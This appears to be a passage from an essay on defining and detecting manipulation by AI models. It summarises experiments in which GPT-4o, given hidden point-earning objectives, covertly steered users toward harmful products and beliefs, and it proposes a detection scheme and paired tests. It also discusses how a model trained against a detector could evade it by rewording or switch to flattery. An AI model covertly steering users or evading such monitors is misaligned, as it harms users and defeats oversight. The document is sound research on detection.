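**Hidden aims.** Sabour and colleagues also studied something close to covert product promotion. The 233 participants either handled emotional problems or chose products and shops, including a fitness tracker and a weight-loss medicine. In the shopping tasks, one option suited the stated needs and budget, while the others had drawbacks a shopper might miss, such as a low price that depended on a subscription.

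Each person talked to one of three versions of GPT-4o. The neutral version tried to help. The other two earned imaginary points for steering people to a particular bad option, and one of them also had the list of tactics.

| GPT-4o's instructions | Moved to a harmful option, purchases | Moved to a harmful option, emotional problems | Volunteered suspicions about its motives, purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
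| Help the user | 28.3% | 12.8% | 0% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 42.3% | 13.2% |
| Hidden objective and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 28.9% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for purchases, 35.8 per cent for the neutral version and 62.3 per cent for the hidden objective. The list of tactics didn't lead more participants to a harmful option, but it seems to have made them more suspicious. More than three-quarters of every group still called the assistant helpful.

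Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to cause harm. That is a fair warning to companies, but even the version without the list was given the participant's personality traits and instructed to consider their vulnerabilities and choose a strategy before each reply. The experiment shows that GPT-4o doesn't need a list of manipulative tactics, but not that a hidden objective works without any manipulative technique.

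The subject matters in practice because many companies are starting to put sponsored content in AI conversations or to sell through AI agents, as Bengio and colleagues note.

**Labels that don't predict effects.** *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) tested whether existing detectors can identify conversations that change people's minds. In the study, 1,035 British and American adults discussed an everyday question with GPT-4o, such as whether to start investing. Depending on the condition, the model had a harmful hidden incentive (for example, to encourage risky investments or dependence on AI), a hidden incentive to promote the person's wellbeing, or no hidden incentive. Participants rated a related belief before and after the conversation, and their ratings changed by an average of about 16 points out of 100, counting shifts in either direction.

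Shen and colleagues then ran detection prompts from four earlier projects on every conversation. The detectors' results had almost no correlation with how far the person's belief had moved. A rating of the model's truthfulness did no better, with a correlation of 0.004. Only a general rating of persuasiveness was significantly related to the change, with a correlation of 0.14. But when the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict each person's final rating from the transcript, the predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.46. The transcripts therefore contain evidence of influence that the standard labels don't capture.

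This is awkward for both definitions, but the measure counts people who moved away from the model's aim as well as those who moved towards it. A detector could also correctly flag an attempt to manipulate somebody who wasn't fooled. Shen and colleagues didn't test a detector built around deadlines, exits and outside checks, which might do better or worse than the ones they tried.

### How much a structural definition would miss

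On the evidence so far, defining manipulation by the actions an AI pressures users toward would miss most of the influence that researchers have measured. In DeepMind's policy studies, 31 per cent of people flipped their view after reading cards, 46 per cent after talking to the covert-goal model and 49 per cent after talking to the model with cue instructions. About four-fifths of the increase over the cards occurred without those instructions, and many of the cues that the judge counted weren't structural. The definition seems to fit the purchases in Sabour and colleagues' experiment even less well, since harmful shifts occurred in about 60 per cent of cases but urgency appeared in 3 per cent of responses.

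Pressure is more common per conversation than a per-response cue rate suggests. If cues fell at random, a rate of 8.8 per cent would put at least one cue in 37 per cent of five-response conversations, and a rate of 30.3 per cent would put at least one in 84 per cent. The true figures are likely to be lower because cues probably cluster in some conversations, but a single "don't ring the bank" can influence a user even if every other message is harmless.

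These experiments also mostly gave everyone the same time, the same ways to leave and the same access to outside advice, so there was little influence from the structure of the decision to find. When De Freitas and colleagues did vary what an AI companion said as people were leaving, people's behaviour changed immediately.

The influence that a definition based on pressured actions would miss is also mostly influence on opinions. The AI conditions outperformed the cards on only two of DeepMind's six behavioural measures, signing a petition and staking the bonus. Such a definition can reasonably overlook some changes of mind that don't lead to action, though opinions about vaccines or elections can do harm without an immediate action.

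A definition based on pressure toward particular actions leaves out some ordinary persuasion. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which three exchanges with an AI reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 16.5 percentage points, an effect that lasted at least two months. Rational persuasion is supposed to give people good evidence that still convinces them after they have had time to think about it, so a definition of manipulation should not include it.

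DeepMind's covert-goal condition is harder to classify. The model argued for one side without disclosing this, which is manipulation on the hidden-influence view. But the cards were one-sided too, and the large effects in finance may be partly because people learned more by asking questions than by reading. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because it can't separate the two kinds of influence.

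The shopping assistant is more worrying. The user asks which tracker suits their budget, and the assistant, while appearing impartial, steers them to a worse one because it earns points for doing so. This counts as manipulation under almost any account except one based on pressure. Klenk would call it careless influence, and a content-based definition could count the pretence of impartiality as a false impression. Under a structural definition, it isn't manipulation if the assistant sets no deadline, accepts a refusal and lets the user look elsewhere.

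When an AI adviser keeps quiet about a commission, a duty to disclose it would address the problem more directly than stretching "blocked verification" to cover the case. The adviser hasn't discouraged anyone from checking, and a term that wide would apply to most shops. The warnings in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* greatly weakened the chatbot's influence, which suggests that much of it depended on people not knowing what the chatbot was doing. A good argument should lose less of its influence when listeners learn who is paying for it, although people sometimes reject sound advice because it comes from a salesman.

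## How to detect pressured actions in a conversation

Shen and colleagues ran detectors for manipulative tactics on their transcripts, and the results were almost unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved. A detector for pressured actions would start with what the assistant urges the user to do. The coding scheme below shows one way this could work. It is untested, and others could reasonably set its boundaries differently.

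### Coding the action first

The coder, who could be a person or an LLM judge, reads the whole conversation and lists each action that the assistant urges. For example, the coder lists "Move the money by three" but leaves out a remark that another account pays more, unless the assistant goes on to recommend switching. The coder then records the same details about every listed action. These are the entries for the ten-minute transfer (case B) and the carbon monoxide alarm (case C).

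| Field | What the coder records | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | What the assistant urges | Move savings to another account | Leave the house, then call the emergency services |
| Stakes | What the user loses if the advice is wrong | Possibly a large part of their savings | A few minutes outdoors |
| Reversibility | Whether the user can undo it soon and cheaply | Perhaps not | Yes |
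| Deadline | How long the user has, what sets the limit, and who raised it | Ten minutes; another bank's offer; the assistant | No time to spare; the gas; the user, by reporting the alarm |
| Postponing | Whether the assistant offers or resists it | Not offered | Not offered |
| Refusing | Whether the assistant accepts or resists it | Doesn't come up | Doesn't come up |
| Outside advice | Whether the assistant encourages or discourages it | Discourages ringing the bank | Sends the user to the emergency services |
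| Checking | Whether someone competent and independent could check in time | Only the bank, and barely | Yes, once the user is outside |
| Who gains | The user, the operator, someone else, or unknown | Unknown | The user |

The coder flags an action if a mistake would cost the user a lot and be hard to undo, and if the conversation also contains at least two of the three structural features. Each feature needs a threshold:

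- Urgency counts if the deadline leaves less time than a proper check would take.
- Foreclosed deliberation counts if the assistant resists when the user tries to refuse, wait or leave. Failing to mention those options isn't enough.
- Blocked verification counts if the assistant discourages a competent outside source and the user has no other that they could reach in time.

The rule ignores who gains and who set the deadline. The coder records them because they tell a reviewer what to look up next.

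This rule flags the transfer because the user risks their savings, has ten minutes to act, and is told not to call the one source that could help. It doesn't flag the alarm, because the user can go back inside afterwards.

It misses the calm falsehood (case A), where the assistant only urges the user to think it over for a weekend. It also misses the flatterer (case D). A coder might find some recommendations about money or friends in those weeks of praise, but no deadline, no resistance to a refusal and no warning against other advisers.

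Small changes to the cases produce more errors. If the assistant invents the gas leak so that a burglar can get in, the rule still does not flag it, because leaving the house is as easy to undo as before. The rule does flag an honest adviser who tells a dissident to flee the country tonight and not to trust any local lawyer. It does not flag the companion apps' pleas at goodbye, because one extra minute is a small loss, unless the coder adds up a month of goodbyes. It also flags the transfer even when it is the best financial decision the user ever makes, though this is an error only for people who think manipulation must have a bad outcome.

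### Single replies and whole conversations

Many published tests label one reply at a time by tactic, as in DarkBench (Kran et al.) and DeepMind's eight cues (Akbulut et al.). This is quick and can support a warning while the user is still typing. It would probably catch case B if the deadline and the remark about the bank came in the same message. It might well flag the alarm too, because a label for urgency doesn't record whether the user can walk back in.

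Labelling each reply separately works worst when the assistant discredits other advisers days before it gives the user a deadline. It might criticise the user's brother on Monday and banks on Wednesday, then recommend a savings account on Friday and say the offer closes in ten minutes. A labeller who reads only Friday's message sees a recommendation with a true deadline, but the user has already heard reasons to distrust both sources they would normally ask.

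Some evidence suggests that pressure does build up like this. In *CogManip*'s four-turn conversations, emotional blackmail and attempts to foster dependency appeared mainly in the later turns. *HRGuard* (2026), a benchmark about manipulation in relationships, spreads each scenario over five turns for a similar reason. The first turn only establishes the relationship, and the requests for help become more practical after that. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (2026) finds that developers also train models mostly on data that treats each prompt and response in isolation, so the models miss gradual shifts in a user's stance.

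Reading whole conversations also keeps small errors from adding up. If a detector wrongly flags 2 per cent of innocent replies, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one reply in about 33 per cent (1 − 0.98²⁰) of innocent conversations with twenty replies. A coder who gives each conversation a single verdict can make at most one such error per conversation, though a longer transcript gives them more to misread.

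Analysing whole conversations takes time, delays the verdict and intrudes on privacy. In case B, a verdict at the end comes after the money has gone. Repeating the analysis after every reply would avoid that delay, but would again give the detector twenty chances to be wrong. A detector that needs a week of conversations also intrudes more than one that needs a single reply. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a survey in which 82 per cent of participants rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. They chose an openly available classifier for their barking dog partly so that a later version could run on the user's own device.

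### Whether coders agree

A coding scheme is useful only if different coders apply it the same way. Coders agree moderately well about manipulation in general. In *MentalManip* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), 17 students labelled dialogues from film scripts, with three students labelling each dialogue. Their agreement on whether a dialogue was manipulative was 0.596 (Fleiss' kappa), and all three students agreed on 2,915 of the final 4,000 dialogues.

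The same data gives a reason not to rely on tone. Wang and colleagues ran an emotion classifier on the dialogues and found a similar mix of emotions in the manipulative and non-manipulative ones, with joy and anger the most common in both.

Film characters don't talk like real people, so later projects used other sources of dialogue. *Boosting Large Language Models for Mental Manipulation Detection* (2025) introduces 5,000 dialogues from web videos, while *SELF-PERCEPT* (2025) uses reality shows, which may be less of an improvement over films than they seem. In all of these collections, the manipulation is between people.

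In *ChatbotManip* (2025), Contro, Deol and colleagues had three language models write conversations in which an assistant used one of seven tactics, such as guilt-tripping or peer pressure, or was simply persuasive or helpful. Seven people rated the conversations and saw manipulation in 84 per cent of those with a prescribed tactic, 75 per cent of those where the model was told only to persuade, and 10 per cent of the helpful ones.

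The raters agreed more on whether an assistant was manipulative than on which tactics it used. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61 for the general verdict and between 0.17 and 0.59 for the individual tactics. Alpha can look low when most items deserve the same label, but Gwet's AC1, which is less sensitive to this, shows a similar gap, with 0.80 for the general verdict and 0.24 for gaslighting. A detection scheme that depends on naming the tactic is therefore at a disadvantage.

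Coders agree far more when the categories concern one definite action. In a study by De Freitas and colleagues, two people classified companion apps' replies to users' goodbyes, and their agreement ranged from 0.91 to 1, depending on the app. This is the best evidence for building a scheme around actions, but the task was easy. A reply like "No, you're not going" is easy to classify, and the coders didn't have to judge how much the user stood to lose. Two people could easily disagree about whether moving savings to another bank is reversible.

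LLM judges need testing on innocent conversations as well as manipulative ones. DeepMind's harder validation set came from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. It contained no obviously innocent replies, so it can't show how often the judge would raise false alarms in ordinary use. Akbulut and colleagues also generated simulated conversations in which the model's only instruction was to help someone decide, and conversations like these would be better for measuring false alarms.

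A detector can also be less accurate in use than in testing. Poonsiriwong and colleagues' classifier matched their script of planted dark patterns 92 per cent of the time on the conversations they used to choose it, and about 80 per cent of the time in the experiment itself. Some of that gap arose because the chatbot didn't always produce the dark pattern the script called for.

A judge model may also be lenient towards models from its own family. Kran and colleagues found signs that the Gemini judge rated Gemini models' replies as less biased towards their own brand than the GPT and Claude judges did. An evaluator should probably use a judge from a different developer than the model being tested, or use several judges.

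### False alarms when manipulation is rare

Even an accurate detector of manipulative pressure produces mostly false alarms if such pressure is rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations contain it. A detector that catches 90 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest will raise 90 true alarms and 0.02 × 99,900 = 1,998 false ones. Its precision, the share of alarms that are true, is 90 / 2,088, or about 4 per cent.

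Pressure toward an action plausibly occurs in on the order of one in a thousand conversations. *Who's in Charge?* examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations and found severe potential for disempowering the user in fewer than one in a thousand. Disempowerment potential is not the same as pressure, and its rates were substantially higher in personal areas such as relationships and lifestyle.

Requiring two structural features instead of one makes the detector stricter. Suppose it now catches 70 per cent of manipulative conversations and wrongly flags 0.2 per cent of the others.

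| Detector | Manipulative conversations per 100,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 100 | 90 | 1,998 | 4% |
| Two features | 100 | 70 | 200 | 26% |
| One feature | 1,000 | 900 | 1,980 | 31% |
| Two features | 1,000 | 700 | 198 | 78% |

The stricter rule misses 20 more of the 100 manipulative conversations but avoids about 1,800 false alarms. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each flag, the work falls from 174 hours to about 23. The bottom half of the table shows that choosing which conversations to monitor helps just as much. Monitoring only sales assistants, or only conversations about money, could raise precision without changing the detector.

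The improvement depends on honest conversations rarely showing both features. In this example, only a tenth of the honest conversations that show one feature also show the other. On a medical advice line the share could be much higher, since a real emergency often leaves no time to ask anyone else.

While building their dataset, Wang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to find manipulative dialogues in a large collection of film scripts. They read 1,378 of the dialogues it flagged and judged only 464, about a third, to be manipulative.

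Test scores can hide how many false alarms a detector would raise in real use, because most test sets contain far more manipulation than real life does. *SELF-PERCEPT* uses a balanced mix, and about 70 per cent of the dialogues in *MentalManip* are manipulative. Contro and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 96 per cent of the manipulative conversations in their set, with a precision of 87 per cent. But their raters considered roughly two-thirds of the conversations manipulative, so that precision means Gemini wrongly flagged nearly 30 per cent of the others. If only 100 conversations in 100,000 were manipulative, the same error rates would give 96 true alarms and about 29,000 false ones. The real number of false alarms should be lower, because conversations about recipes, for example, would be easier to clear than the ones in this set. But Contro and colleagues warn that large-scale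 monitoring would probably produce far too many.

At 26 per cent precision, about three in four flags are false alarms. A flag is therefore enough reason for a person to read the conversation, but too weak a reason to fine a company or cut the conversation off. Sending every flag directly to users could also make them distrust honest assistants, which *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* treats as a harm in itself.

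A regulator who wants only the overall rate of manipulation can correct for false alarms without reading any conversations. If a detector flags a share *f* of all conversations, catches a share *c* of the manipulative ones and wrongly flags a share *b* of the others, the true rate is (*f* − *b*) / (*c* − *b*). In the opening example this is (0.02088 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), which is the correct 0.1 per cent. But if *b* is 1.9 per cent, the same share of flags gives a rate of 0.21 per cent, so a mistake of a tenth of a percentage point in the false alarm rate can more than double the estimate.

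### Paired tests

A tester who can run the model can avoid much of this difficulty with a paired test. The tester gives the model the same scenario twice, with one fact changed, and compares how it behaves.

| What the tester changes | What to look for |
|---|---|
| The savings offer closes at three, or stays open until Friday | The model hurries the user even when there is plenty of time |
| The operator earns a commission on the transfer, or earns nothing | The model discourages checking more often when there is a commission |
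| The user can reverse the transfer, or can't | The model presses just as hard when a mistake would be permanent |

The tester writes the offer's terms, so they know whether it closes at three or runs until Friday. If the model gives a three o'clock deadline when the offer runs until Friday, it has invented that deadline. If it gives the three o'clock deadline only when it is real, it may just be passing on useful information, although it could still be wrong to tell the user not to ring the bank.

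The commission pair, one version of the conversation with a commission and one without, tests whose interest the pressure serves. A model's responses vary from run to run, so the tester has to repeat each version many times. Suppose the model discourages the user from ringing the bank in 24 of 200 runs with a commission and 6 of 200 without. The difference is 9 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.6, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The tester can make this comparison without knowing what the model intended or deciding whether any one of the 24 conversations was manipulative.

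Coding errors also matter less in this comparison. A judge that wrongly marks 2 per cent of innocent conversations should do so about equally often in both versions, so the errors mostly cancel when the tester subtracts one rate from the other.

*CogManip* includes a similar experiment. It ran DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4 through the scenarios again, once with instructions to respect the user's autonomy and once with instructions to pursue a particular outcome, such as keeping the user talking. DeepSeek's scores for emotional blackmail and fostering dependency fell under the autonomy instructions and rose under the outcome instructions, while the simulated user's resistance to GPT-5.4 hardly changed. Both sets of instructions tell the model fairly directly how to behave. A subtler test would be to mention a commission without telling the model what to do about it.

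Pairs of dialogues can also test the detector. *HRGuard* contains 500 original dialogues and 500 paraphrases with the same roles, difficulty and correct labels. If a detector labels a dialogue and its paraphrase differently, it is responding to the wording.

A paired test can still miss pressure. A model that pressures users equally with and without a commission will show no difference between the two versions, so the tester also has to check how often it applies pressure in each. A model that detects that the scenario is a test may behave better than usual. An outsider who doesn't know what instructions a bank has given its assistant can't reproduce them, which is a reason for regulators to ask for them.

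### Training a model against the detector

A developer with a working detector will be tempted to train against it by penalising the model for every flagged conversation. The model may then stop pressuring people, or it may learn to pressure them in ways the detector doesn't flag. The second outcome would be an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target.

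*Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) reviews mixed evidence on training models with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal states. In one experiment it describes, penalising a model according to a probe's output made the model less sycophantic. In another, models learned during training to evade simple probes, though some more robust designs still worked.

Phrases are easier to change than internal states. "The offer closes at three" could become "rates like this don't usually last", which contains no deadline for a coder to record. The assistant could give a long, friendly explanation that lasts until the bank has closed, instead of advising against ringing it. It could also say "Do ask your bank if you're unsure" at two minutes to three. That sentence would count as encouraging outside advice, so the scheme separately records whether the user had time to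 check. The training rewards any wording that keeps the effect and avoids the flag, so these evasions can appear without anyone thinking of them.

A model penalised for pressuring users might also learn to flatter them instead, which the scheme can't detect at all. *Who's in Charge?* found that users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential to disempower them, so a developer who penalises pressure while rewarding users' approval could end up training the model to flatter.

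Developers can guard against this by keeping at least one detector out of training and checking whether its results diverge from those of the detector they train against. They can also measure what people do, for example by counting how many volunteers in a test with play money call the bank before moving their savings. A model can't improve that number by rephrasing a sentence.

Reviewers can look for manipulative conversations that the detector missed by reading a random sample of unflagged ones, but this takes a lot of reading. In the example with two features, the roughly 99,730 unflagged conversations include 30 manipulative ones, so a reviewer would read more than 3,300 on average for each one they found. Planting known examples of pressure and counting how many the detector misses is much less work, but it tests only the kinds of pressure that somebody has thought of.

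### Where someone has to check the facts

Case A needs a fact-check, but no structural feature will trigger one, so the stakes have to be the trigger. Whenever a user is considering something costly and hard to undo, the coder should list the claims the decision depends on, and someone should check them, even if the assistant shows no urgency. This adds a lot of work. If one conversation in fifty concerned such a decision, 2,000 in every 100,000 would need checking, compared with the 270 that the two-feature rule flags.

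Reviewers need to check an emergency if the assistant announced it. In case C, the user reported the alarm, so the reviewer can reasonably take it as real. In the burglar's version, the assistant brought up the gas leak, and the "deadline" entry in the scheme would show this. The reviewer can't check for gas directly, but they can ask what the assistant based its claim on. If it had no sensor reading and no report from the user, it made the leak up.

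The coder also can't tell from a transcript whether an outside source is independent. An assistant that says "Ring this number and they'll confirm it" appears to encourage verification, but so does the fake police officer in the telephone fraud, so someone has to find out whose number it is.

The entry for who gains will often remain "unknown" until somebody sees the operator's contracts, but the conversation sometimes contains a clue, such as a product recommendation the user didn't ask for. If an assistant recommends a savings account in the middle of a conversation about holidays, a reviewer has good reason to ask who pays a commission on it. In *Is this Chatbot Trying to Sell Something?*, Deol, Contro and Brandão (2025) generated 630 conversations to study whether classifiers can distinguish requested product recommendations from unrequested ones.
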